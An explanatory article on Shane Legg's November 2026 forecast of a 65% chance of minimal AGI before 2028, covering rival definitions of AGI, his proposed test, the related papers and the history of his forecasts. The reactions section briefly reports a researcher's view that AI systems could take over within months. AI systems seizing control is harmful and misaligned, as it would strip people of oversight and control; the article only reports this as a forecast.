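# Shane Legg's November 2026 forecast of minimal AGI before 2028

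## What Shane Legg said in November 2026

On 25 November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist, put the chance that someone will build "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the broad range of cognitive tasks people can do. Minimal AGI is Legg's name for the lowest level of AGI, an AI that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do.

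Legg made the forecast in two short replies on X. Someone had asked him whether his timelines, the dates by which he expects AI to reach certain milestones, had changed. Legg answered that minimal AGI before 2028 was "over 50% likely". He then put the figure at 65% and added that he would be speaking the next day to someone who tracks key metrics. He did not name a model, cite a measurement or give a reason, and he did not say which metrics he meant or whether the public can see them.

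Legg gave his 65% before the conversation about metrics, so it looks more like the running estimate of someone who thinks about the subject daily than the result of a calculation he had just finished.

### The term AGI

The word "general" distinguishes AGI from most earlier AI, such as chess programs and spam filters, which each do one job. In a 2023 profile of Legg, TIME described AGI as AI that can do "practically any cognitive task a human can do", which is roughly how most people in the field would define it. This definition leaves open which human is meant, and most people could not write a great symphony, though a few have. Depending on the answer, AGI may be years off or already here, and prominent people have recently made both claims.

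In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said slightly more cautiously, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term once appeared only in technical papers and that its meaning has slipped as it spread.

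Legg's forecast is rather cautious by comparison. More than two months after Huang and Brockman spoke, he still thought even minimal AGI, his lowest threshold, was in the future, and he gave a more than one-in-three chance that nobody would reach it by the end of 2027. He is probably talking about a different event from theirs, one he has at least tried to define, rather than lagging behind the news.

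### Shane Legg

Legg has a better claim than most to define AGI, since he helped popularise the term. According to TIME, the physicist Mark Gubrud used it first, in 1997. Legg came up with it independently in 2002 and promoted it with Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had once been his boss. In 2003 Legg, who had been working as a software engineer, started a doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland, under Marcus Hutter, who is known for a mathematical theory of an ideally intelligent agent. Legg's thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", won a prize.

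In 2009, as a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, Legg met Demis Hassabis. The two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, intending from the start to build AGI. Legg was chief scientist until April 2023, when DeepMind, by then part of Google, merged with Google Brain, the company's other AI laboratory. He then took his current title. He also led the technical AGI safety team, which tries to ensure that powerful systems behave as their makers intend.

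Legg told TIME that he used to bring up the arrival of AGI, and its dangers, with job applicants to see how they reacted, because many people found such talk "completely bonkers". In the same profile, he gave a 70% chance that he and others would have solved the problem of keeping powerful AI under control by 2028.

Legg can presumably see models that Google has not released, which few outside forecasters can. But he also works for a company that gains if investors, customers and recruits believe that AGI is close. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported in September that the company regards AGI as close and has set up an institute to study what comes next. It seems reasonable to discount Legg's forecast for his employer's interest, but probably only a little, because he settled on 2028 when he was still a software engineer with nothing to sell, years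 before DeepMind existed.

### What a 65% chance means here

Legg's 65% is his degree of belief that minimal AGI will arrive before 2028. It cannot be a frequency, because the period before 2028 will happen only once. By contrast, a die lands on six about once in six throws, which anyone can check by throwing it many times.

A standard way to make a degree of belief precise is to ask which bets it would make fair. If a ticket pays one dollar if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 and nothing otherwise, someone who believes the probability is 65% should be willing to buy it at any price below 65 cents and sell it at any price above. A person who would pay only 20 cents disagrees with Legg by 45 percentage points. This precision is the main advantage of a number over a phrase like "more likely than not", which fits 51% and 95% equally well.

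Legg gave minimal AGI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. That leaves a 35% chance that it won't, slightly more than the chance of rolling a five or a six on a die, so a miss alone would not show that his forecast was wrong. Forecasters are usually judged on calibration, which means that about 65 of every 100 events they give a 65% chance should happen. No one, including Legg, has made 100 forecasts about the arrival of AGI whose outcomes are already known.

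A single outcome can still shift credit from one forecaster to another. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance at 20%. If minimal AGI arrives in time, Legg will have given the actual outcome 65% and the sceptic 20%, a ratio of 3.25 to 1 in Legg's favour. If it does not, the sceptic will have given the actual outcome 80% and Legg 35%, a ratio of about 2.3 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. An observer who started out trusting the two equally would then favour one of them, perhaps quite strongly, but neither ratio is large enough to justify dismissing the other forecaster.

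### What the wording commits him to

"Before 2028" means by 31 December 2027, a little over 13 months after Legg's post. This is stricter than "by 2028", which is how people usually repeat older versions of his forecast, because some take "by 2028" to include all of that year.

Legg's two replies are consistent, because his first answer of "over 50%" already included 65%. The second reply made his estimate more exact without raising it.

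Legg gave a 65% chance of minimal AGI by the end of 2027. This implies that his median, the date by which he thinks it is as likely as not to have arrived, falls before 2028, because the probability must pass 50% before it reaches 65%. He did not state a median or say how the probability builds up over the months, so its exact date is unknown.

As a rough calculation, if minimal AGI has the same chance, *p*, of arriving in each month until it arrives, the chance of getting through all 13.2 months without it is (1 − *p*) raised to the power 13.2. On Legg's figure, that must equal 0.35, so *p* is about 7.6%, and the chance that minimal AGI has arrived reaches 50% in the middle of August 2027. Legg has not endorsed the assumption of a constant monthly chance. If the monthly chance rises as the systems improve, which seems more realistic, the 50% point comes later in the year.

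The forecast leaves open what happens in the remaining 35% of cases. Two people could accept Legg's number and still disagree about how long the wait would be if minimal AGI didn't arrive before 2028. One might expect it in the spring of 2028, while the other might think that the current approach to AI had stopped making progress and that the wait would last decades. For anyone planning a career or a pension, that difference may matter more than the difference between 55% and 65%.

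In the replies, Legg also did not predict that Google would build minimal AGI, or that whoever built it would release it. A system that existed only inside a laboratory on the last day of 2027 would seem to count, though he did not address that case. He made no claim about wages or jobs, and he was not predicting full AGI, his term for AI that matches the best human scientists and composers, which he has said would come several years after minimal AGI.

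### Reactions

Two days after the replies, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) discussed them alongside a run of scientific results from the same month. The article calls Legg one of the field's most "famously steady" forecasters and says he "quietly" moved his timeline forward. He has been steady enough that even a modest change is newsworthy. Legg told TIME in 2023 that he had held the same view for more than two decades, and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he was still giving even odds in a later interview.

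VentureBeat's framing is more misleading. In its headline, it asks whether the Singularity is upon us, meaning the point at which machine intelligence is so far ahead of people that they can no longer predict or steer what follows. VentureBeat answers "not yet" in the article. Legg's 65% refers to something far more ordinary, an AI on a level with a typical person, and not to a Singularity.

Legg gave no reason for changing his forecast, and plenty of possible reasons were public. Andrew Curran, a commentator who follows the AI companies on X, instead took the change as a sign of progress inside Google. That inference is understandable, since Legg had access to unreleased models and his forecast had hardly moved in twenty years.

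Some of them were only days old. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately published proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ, which settled a question open since 1979. These results were public when Legg replied, and they came from Google's rivals. They may not be a reason to change anyone's estimate of when AI will match a *typical* person, since a typical person could not follow the proofs, let alone find them. But they show that a forecaster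 could feel that progress was speeding up without having secret information.

Other forecasters were revising their timelines at the same time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected some of these revisions on 18 November, a week before Legg's replies. Most of the discussion followed a report from METR, a non-profit that tests how capable AI systems are. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published an update. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI under human control, thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics, but revisions were common enough that one more needs no special explanation.

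Evidence favours a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that given everything else that happened that month, there was an 80% chance that Legg would raise his number if Google had made a striking unannounced advance, and a 60% chance if it had not. The ratio is 1.33, so someone who thought such an advance 30% likely before reading the replies should think it about 36% likely afterwards. That change is small, and it shrinks further as the public evidence gets stronger.

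The size of Legg's own update supports the same conclusion. If his earlier figure referred to the same deadline, he went from 50% to 65%. That change requires evidence only about 1.9 times as likely if minimal AGI arrives before 2028 as if it does not. The news of November 2026 alone could have supplied it. Google may well have made unannounced advances, as any large laboratory may have at any time, but Legg's two replies are very weak evidence of them.

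## What counts as minimal AGI

Legg's November 2026 replies did not define minimal AGI, but he had defined it in an interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, which his company, Google DeepMind, released on 11 December 2025. In the interview he described three levels of AI and proposed a test for the lowest. Since 2023 he has also co-written at least four papers that set different thresholds at or near this level.

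### Three levels

Legg counts an AI as minimal AGI when it can do "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He explained that a lower bar would let an AI count as generally intelligent while failing at things we expect of people, and that a much higher bar would exclude many people, even though people are the standard example of general intelligence. He used nearly the same words on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, so he does not seem to have lowered the bar since then to make his forecast easier to meet.

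Full AGI covers everything that human minds can do, including inventing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Legg treats it as a separate level because engineers could build an AI that does what people can typically do without knowing how to build one that does what only exceptional people can. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. He did not repeat the interval in November 2026, and he may have changed his mind about that too.

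Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is as general as AGI and far exceeds human ability. Legg admitted he had tried several times to define it precisely and that every attempt had serious problems.

Legg thinks of minimal AGI as the moment in history when machines first belong in roughly the same category as human minds, whereas some people define AGI by its effects, such as faster economic growth. He pointed out that typical people are not Einsteins, so an AI that could do what they do would not necessarily revolutionise the world. His forecast could therefore come true without much visible change by the end of 2027.

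### The test Legg proposes

Fry asked Legg about several rival definitions, including passing Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 questions across many subjects), cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, and turning $100,000 into $1 million. Legg replied that a trading program might make the $1 million and be able to do nothing else. Engineers could build a system for any particular set of tasks, and it might still fail at something almost anybody can do. His own test therefore starts with a fixed set of tasks and continues with an open-ended search for failures.

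The fixed set would contain perhaps thousands of cognitive tasks, and the testers would already know how well people typically do on each. The AI would attempt every task, and if it failed any of them, it would not count as minimal AGI.

An AI that passes then faces a team of people who try to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't. The AI fails if they find even one. Legg would give the team "a month or two" and let them use any method they like, including looking inside the AI. If they have found nothing after a few months, he would accept the AI as minimal AGI for most practical purposes, because any remaining failures would be so hard to find.

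Legg didn't say who would write the tasks, choose the team or rule on disputed failures. The team would need the developer's permission to look inside the model unless the developer had published it.

A single failure can show that an AI is not minimal AGI, but the strength of the evidence from a search that finds none depends on the searchers' skill. Suppose an observer thinks it 50% likely that an AI still has failures of the relevant kind, and that a strong team would have a 90% chance of finding one. If the team finds nothing, the observer should lower the 50% to about 9%. If a weaker team with a 50% chance of finding a failure finds nothing, the observer should lower it only to 33%. A company that picked its own team could therefore make the test much easier to pass without changing its wording.

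### Percentiles of skilled adults

Some of these ideas came from the oldest of the four papers, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), better known as "Levels of AGI". *Position* graded AI systems by generality, the range of tasks they can do, and by performance, how well they do them compared with people. An "Emerging" system equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person. A "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

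Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023, including ChatGPT, as Emerging AGI. They thought Legg's definition best matched Competent AGI, which requires Competent performance on most cognitive tasks.

The word "skilled" raises the bar much more for some tasks than for others. Morris and colleagues would compare an AI's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English, which excludes few people in an English-speaking country. But suppose 2% of adults can program. A Competent AI must then match the median programmer, who programs better than 99% of all adults. Legg didn't mention skilled adults in the interview, so his bar for specialist tasks is much lower than the paper's.

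The paper is more lenient about breadth. Legg told Fry that an AI fails the test if it fails any task in the set. Morris and colleagues expected the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. They had already suggested that testers keep adding new tasks until any undiscovered failures were too unusual to matter in practice.

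They also argued that a system qualifies by what it can do, whether or not anyone deploys it. That argument supports counting an unreleased system towards Legg's forecast.

### Ten faculties

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divided human cognition into ten faculties. Eight of them are basic:

- perception, which means taking in and processing information from the senses
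- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements or computer actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about one's own thinking and controlling it
- executive functions, such as planning, inhibition and switching between ways of thinking

Problem solving and social cognition combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten could not do some real-world tasks that most people can do.

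To measure a system, testers would give it many tasks for each faculty. They would keep the tasks private so that developers could not train the system on the answers, and an independent third party would check the results. A large group of people would do the same tasks under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues suggest a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school (high school in the United States). Their typical person is therefore better educated than the typical adult worldwide, but much less specialised than the skilled adults in the 2023 paper.

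The result is a profile with a percentile for each faculty, so excellent reasoning can't make up for a poor memory. Burnell and colleagues say a system below the median in even one faculty has significant cognitive weaknesses. A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real-world settings.

A system with this profile would be at or above the median in all ten faculties, which most people are not. If the faculties were unrelated, only about 1 person in 1,000 would be above the median in all ten (one half multiplied by itself ten times). The real share would be higher, because people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, but it would still be well under half.

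The method is less suited to testing for full AGI. A system that reached the 99th percentile in every faculty might still not match a great physicist or composer, because a sample of a few thousand people is unlikely to include one. Burnell and colleagues accept that testers would need to investigate further before drawing conclusions from such a score.

### One person's intelligence

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a system about as intelligent as a single human, meaning one that reaches the median human level on most cognitive tasks. The glossary adds "Minimal" before the term, so this appears to be Legg's lowest level.

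"Levels of AGI" treats matching the median adult as the same bar as Competent AGI, but the two differ for any task that most people never learn. Someone who used the paper to judge Legg's forecast would have to decide whether the AI needs to match the median adult at programming or the median programmer.

Genewein and colleagues also set the bar at what people can do today. People become more capable as their tools and education improve, so a bar that moved with them might keep rising. They add that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are. "Minimal" therefore refers to the system's weakest abilities.

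They require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only 2010 technology, since otherwise they could in theory win by building an ASI first. "Levels of AGI" required an ASI only to outperform every individual human across a wide range of tasks.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

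To explain what it means for one system to be more intelligent than another, Genewein and colleagues use a measure from Legg's time as a doctoral student. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

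The symbols have the following meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a machine.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game of chess. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. It lies between 0 and 1.
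- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence, the weighted total of its results.

Suppose there were only two environments, one with a complexity of 3 bits and a weight of 1/8, and the other with a complexity of 10 bits and a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that gets the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.001. A generalist that gets half the reward in each scores about 0.063, more than 60 times as much. Similarly, Legg and Hutter concluded that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it was excellent in one fairly complex environment but useless in the rest.

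The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent that follows the principle does well in simple environments, and Legg and Hutter wanted to reward that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor. Anyone who drops it needs another set of unequal weights, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments can't add up to a finite total.

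The formula is little help in judging the forecast. No program can calculate K for every environment, and Legg and Veness acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that this makes it hard to build a practical test. The formula also contains no human benchmark, so it doesn't give a score at which AGI begins. Genewein and colleagues need only the idea of a continuous scale on which ASI is well above AGI, and they say they don't use the formula literally.

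### An average worker in an economic model

The most recent definition is in a paper by Imas, Koh and Legg dated 31 October 2026, less than four weeks before Legg's forecast. *Organizing Intelligence* models how AI could change companies, with minimal AGI as one of several cases. A minimal AGI must at least match the average person in competence (skill at particular tasks) and coordination (the ability to work with others), but it does not beat the best human at every task.

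Their worked example has 14 workers. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, six writers score the reverse, and two coordinators score 1 at both. A worker's overall competence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, a kind of average that a low score pulls down sharply. It is 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, for each coder or writer, and 1 for each coordinator. The average over all 14 workers is about 1.69.

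An AI that scored 1.7 at both coding and writing would therefore pass on competence, although every coder scores more than five times higher at coding. Other measures of how well a typical person codes give different results for the same 14 workers. The mean coding score is about 4.4. The median is 1, because eight of the 14 can barely code. The median among coders, which is closest to the approach of "Levels of AGI", is 9. Imas and colleagues chose extreme numbers to make their model easy to follow, and real people's skills are less uneven. But the choice of measure matters for any skill that some people have and most lack.

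### One system under five definitions

Suppose an AI does mathematics as well as the best people, writes as well as the average adult, and is at least average at everything else that doesn't depend on learning on the job. But it is very poor at that kind of learning. After it files an invoice wrongly on Monday, its manager explains how the office does it, and on Thursday it makes the same mistake.

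| Definition | What the system must match | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's test in the Google DeepMind interview | Typical people on every cognitive task | No |
| Competent AGI in Morris and colleagues | The median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Probably not |
| Above-median profile in Burnell and colleagues | The median educated adult in all ten faculties | No |
| AGI in Genewein and colleagues | The median person on most cognitive tasks | Arguably |
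| Minimal AGI in Imas and colleagues | The average person's competence and coordination | Depends on the skills in the model |

A system that can't learn new skills over time would probably fail Legg's test. He told Fry that such learning is "incredibly important" and used starting a new job as his example. A set of short tasks might miss this weakness, since it takes several days to show, but the team searching for failures would have weeks to find it.

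The case is less clear for Competent AGI, because a system that needs to pass only most tasks can have some weaknesses. However, Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, though they leave open whether a future benchmark should make such tasks compulsory. A system judged on the ten faculties can't be weak at learning, because learning is one of them, and the system's brilliant mathematics can raise its scores only in others, such as reasoning and problem solving.

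The definition in *From AGI to ASI* is the easiest for the system to meet. The system passes if learning on the job counts as one task among hundreds. But almost any job that lasts more than a few days involves learning, so a tester who counted each of those jobs separately might fail the system. The system would also lose points on the Legg-Hutter measure, because an agent enters each environment without knowing its rules, and a poor learner would do badly in many of them.

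If mathematics replaces coding in the 14-worker example for *Organizing Intelligence*, the system scores 9 at mathematics and an average of 4.4 at writing, so its competence is about 5.9, far above the human average of 1.69. It passes on competence because the example doesn't score learning. If learning is added as a third skill, and every worker scores 5 at it while the system scores 0.5, the system's competence drops to about 1.3. The human average is then about 2.2, so the system fails. Doubling its mathematics score would then raise its competence by only about 2%.

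None of these verdicts would change if AI got better at mathematics, but all of the negative ones could change if it got better at learning. Under most of these definitions, progress on an AI's worst abilities is therefore better evidence for Legg's forecast than another famous mathematical proof.

### Is the bar too vague?

A forecast is useful only if people can later agree on whether it came true. Morris and colleagues conceded that Legg's definition leaves open the questions "what tasks?" and "which people?" A critic could say this would let Legg declare success or ask for more time as he pleased.

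People were disputing whether AGI already existed before Huang and Brockman made their claims. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed with the writer Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. She argued that the field needs clearer milestones either way. Legg has noticed the same problem with forecasts. He told Fry that when people give very different dates for AGI, he often finds that they are using different definitions, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen.

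"Typical" could mean what the median person can do or what nearly everyone can do. Suppose 55% of adults can work out which of two phone contracts is cheaper, and 95% can count the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. An AI that can't count the lines fails on either reading, while one that can't compare the contracts fails only on the first. Legg's own examples suggest the second reading. He mentioned counting lines in a diagram, and judging which of two cars in a picture is really bigger when one is further away.

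A commenter in the online discussion *AGI is Here* suggests making the bar exact by requiring an AI to beat 50% of human participants on every task anyone can define. This has the same problem as the ten faculties, but worse, because there would be thousands of tasks and probably no human would pass them all.

"Cognitive" is easier to define. Legg gave Fry the rule of thumb that a job is probably cognitive work if someone can do all of it remotely with an ordinary laptop. That includes accounting and excludes plumbing. Some tasks, such as calming an angry customer in person, fall in between, but a tester could use the rule in most cases.

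Legg's test answers much of the objection by turning a general argument about typical people into arguments about particular failures. If the team finds a task the AI can't do, and the developer replies that most people can't do it either, someone can give the task to a few hundred adults and count how many succeed. Burnell and colleagues describe how to collect such comparisons. The two sides would still need to agree beforehand on what share of people must be able to do a task for it to count as typical, but that is a much smaller disagreement than whether a machine is generally intelligent.

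The test still doesn't specify a required success rate. An AI that gets each task right 99.9% of the time would average about five mistakes on a set of 5,000 tasks, and its chance of making none would be under 1%. A careful person would fail too. The rule that any failure disqualifies the AI makes sense only if it refers to tasks the AI fails consistently, and Legg didn't say how many attempts it should get.

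Slow tasks are harder to test. A new employee may take six months to become good at a job, and no team can check that in two months. The article *how to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a more direct test of learning at work. An AI might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with continuing feedback, and it would pass if it did the work as well as a skilled human. This would test on-the-job learning, which a set of short tasks could easily miss, but its standard is higher than Legg's because a typical person is not a skilled call-centre operator.

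Nobody seems to have a complete set of tasks ready either. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues judged that existing benchmarks could not reliably measure the ten faculties. They found large gaps in the benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and were working with academics to fill them.

It may be unclear at the end of 2027 whether Legg's forecast has come true. If a company finished a system that December, a team that searched for three months would not report until March 2028. Legg predicted that someone would *build* minimal AGI before 2028, so a system that passed in March could still make him right, provided the company hadn't improved it in the meantime.

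Legg expects the argument over definitions to end within some years, when AI systems will be so capable at so many things that people will simply call them AGI. He may be right, but his forecast has a fixed date. The details of the test will hardly matter if the best system at the end of 2027 fails at things a child can do, or if people search for months and find no failures, but they will matter a great deal if the system has a few odd failures that experts need weeks to find.

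## Where the 2028 date comes from and how much the forecast changed

Legg's original date for AGI was 2025. In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that he had spent the past decade predicting "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. He introduced the 2028 date in the same post, and most of his forecasts since have included it. TIME reported in 2023 that he had not changed his mind, and Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*, an online profile, describes him as consistent for sixteen years.

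Legg's date has hardly moved, but 2028 was 18 years away when he first mentioned it and 13 months away in November 2026. Since he still gives it even odds, he now thinks minimal AGI is much more likely to arrive in those 13 months than he did at first.

### The argument from computing power and data

Legg says he formed his view around 2001, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. (The blog post implies 1999, but nothing here depends on the difference.) He explained the reasoning to Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview from October 2023:

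1. Computing power and the quantity of data in the world would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades.
2. This growth would make scalable algorithms more valuable, meaning algorithms that keep improving as they get more computation and data. Researchers would have a strong incentive to look for them and would very likely find some.
3. Better algorithms would make computers and data more valuable in turn, which would attract more investment.
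4. During the 2020s, researchers would be able to train models on significantly more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. Big advances would follow and eventually lead to AGI.

The part about hardware has held up well. In 2009 Legg plotted the speed of the world's fastest computers over the previous 50 years and predicted that they would reach about 10^18 calculations per second by 2020. The American supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022. By October 2023 Legg thought the part about data had also come true.

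The weak step is from computers and data to algorithms. A strong incentive to find something doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it by a particular year. Anyone can extend a line on a graph to estimate when computers will reach a certain speed, but nobody has a similar graph for when researchers will have the ideas they need. The roboticist Hans Moravec is the usual warning. According to Scene Wiki's *Moore’s Law*, he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would exist by 2010, and computers reached the speed he had projected two years early, but the AI did not follow. (Some readers think he was predicting only the hardware.)

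Legg acknowledged this gap in 2009, when he wrote that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle and that the main question was "whether we can find the right algorithms". So his date combined a projection of hardware with a guess about how long the research would take.

He was optimistic about the research because of what neuroscientists had learned about the brain. He was working among them at University College London at the time, and their findings looked to him like "a fairly sensible looking AGI design". For example, the brain learns from rewards in much the same way as some algorithms that computer scientists already used. He argued that each such hint greatly reduces the number of designs an engineer has to consider. He found the cortex, the brain's outer layer, the hardest part to explain. He didn't expect neuroscientists to be much help with it for at least five years,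 but he guessed that machine-learning researchers would build something to fill its role within ten.

Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, objected that human intelligence is not algorithmic, so faster computers would not automatically produce it, but Legg hadn't said that they would. Al Fin also argued, more persuasively, that engineers who can't copy a working example usually take longer, which was a fair reason to expect a later date. Researchers nevertheless made a great deal of progress without a full explanation of the cortex. In the 2023 interview, Legg described large language models as extremely good sequence predictors and said that getting from such a predictor to a very general AGI was "just sort of another step". He had argued much the same in his doctoral thesis, before anyone had built such a predictor.

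Legg was a little too optimistic about the timing of an intermediate goal. On 31 December 2011 he predicted an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He expected it to learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and to solve simple problems, including new ones. The closest match is probably Gato, a single DeepMind model that could handle images, video games and physical actions. DeepMind published it in 2022, more than two years after his deadline, and it could not process sound. Researchers might have built something similar by 2019 if they had tried hard, but hardly anyone was trying.

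So both the fast computer and the proto-AGI came two or three years late. A similar delay to Legg's original date of 2025 would put AGI in 2027 or 2028. But two delays are too few to establish a pattern, and AGI could be delayed longer because the last part of a research problem may well be the hardest.

### The forecasts from 2009 to 2026

In the 2009 post, Legg replaced his single year with a spread of probabilities. The most likely year was still 2025, but the expected value, the average of the possible years weighted by their probabilities, was 2028. He said he had become more systematic, not more pessimistic, and the probability he gave to the years between 2030 and 2040 pulled the average up. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He also took the early part of that range seriously. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, reported that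 Legg had ended a talk in London that October with a scenario for the early 2020s.

The researcher Carl Shulman questioned the 90% in the comments. He argued that if others with similar knowledge would give very different dates, Legg needed to explain why they disagreed before he could be so confident. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and computing trends, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, but he admitted this was "quite likely a selection bias". Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, who knew both AI and neuroscience and disagreed strongly. Legg answered that Tenenbaum approached the subject from cognitive science, which he didn't expect to be much use for building AGI. This was a weak answer, because Legg dismissed Tenenbaum's field without explaining what Tenenbaum had got wrong.

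Legg gave a much wider range in a 2011 interview with the website LessWrong. When asked for the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress, he answered 2018, 2028 and 2050. That left a 10% chance for the years after 2050. His 2009 forecast had left only about 5% for the years after 2036, assuming he split the 10% outside his range evenly between earlier and later years.

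In the post of 31 December 2011, he wrote that his prediction was unchanged, with a mode (most likely year) of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Those figures fit the narrower range from 2009 better than the one he had given LessWrong earlier in 2011. He seems to have thought more carefully about the middle of the distribution than about how long AGI might take if things went badly.

| When | Event | Forecast |
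|---|---|---|
| Around 2001 | Roughly human-level AGI | 2025 |
| December 2009 | Roughly human-level AGI | Most likely 2025, expected value 2028, 90% between 2018 and 2036 |
| 2011 interview | Human-level machine intelligence | 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028, 90% by 2050 |
| 31 December 2011 | Human-level AGI | Most likely 2025, mean 2028 |
| October 2023 | AGI | 50% by 2028 |
| December 2025 | Minimal AGI | 50% by 2028 |
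| November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

Scene Wiki's *Shane Legg* quotes a vaguer forecast from 2022, "maybe we will have an AGI in a decade", which points to about 2032. In October 2023 Legg again gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and joked that people would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong. He said he would not be surprised if AGI took longer, because research often runs into unexpected problems.

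Legg added the word "minimal" to his forecast between that interview and the one with Hannah Fry in December 2025. He told Fry that minimal AGI could arrive in roughly two years, according to The Decoder. Some later accounts apply the new term to his earlier forecasts. Frontier Voices says he gave even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028 as early as 2009, but his post that year used neither the word "minimal" nor a 50% figure.

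### What the 2011 forecast implies now

Legg's three answers in the 2011 interview are enough to estimate what he should believe in November 2026 if all he had learned about AI since then was that nobody had built AGI.

In his December 2011 post, Legg describes the forecast as a log-normal distribution, a probability curve that rises fairly quickly and falls slowly, leaving some chance of a very long wait. The logarithm of the waiting time follows an ordinary bell curve. Counting from the start of 2011, his three answers correspond to waits of 7, 17 and 39 years, whose natural logarithms are 1.946, 2.833 and 3.664.

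On a bell curve, the 10% and 90% points are each 1.28 standard deviations from the middle. The gap between 1.946 and 2.833 implies a standard deviation of 0.69, and the gap between 2.833 and 3.664 implies 0.65. These are close, so a log-normal curve with a median of 17 years and a spread of 0.67 fits all three answers well. The chance that AGI arrives within *t* years is then:

F(t) = Φ((ln t − ln 17) / 0.67)

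Φ (phi) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. Legg posted his new forecast about 15.9 years after the start of 2011, and 2028 begins exactly 17 years after the start of 2011.

- F(15.9) = Φ(−0.10) = 0.460
- F(17) = Φ(0) = 0.500

Across 1,000 possible futures as Legg might have seen them in 2011, AGI arrives by late November 2026 in 460, between then and the end of 2027 in 40, and later in 500. It has not arrived, so the 460 are ruled out. AGI arrives before 2028 in 40 of the remaining 540, or about 7.4%.

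*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses the same principle to forecast AGI. It treats each year of failure as evidence about how hard the problem is. Each such year lowers the chance of success by a fixed date, both because less time is left and because a longer wait suggests the problem may be harder.

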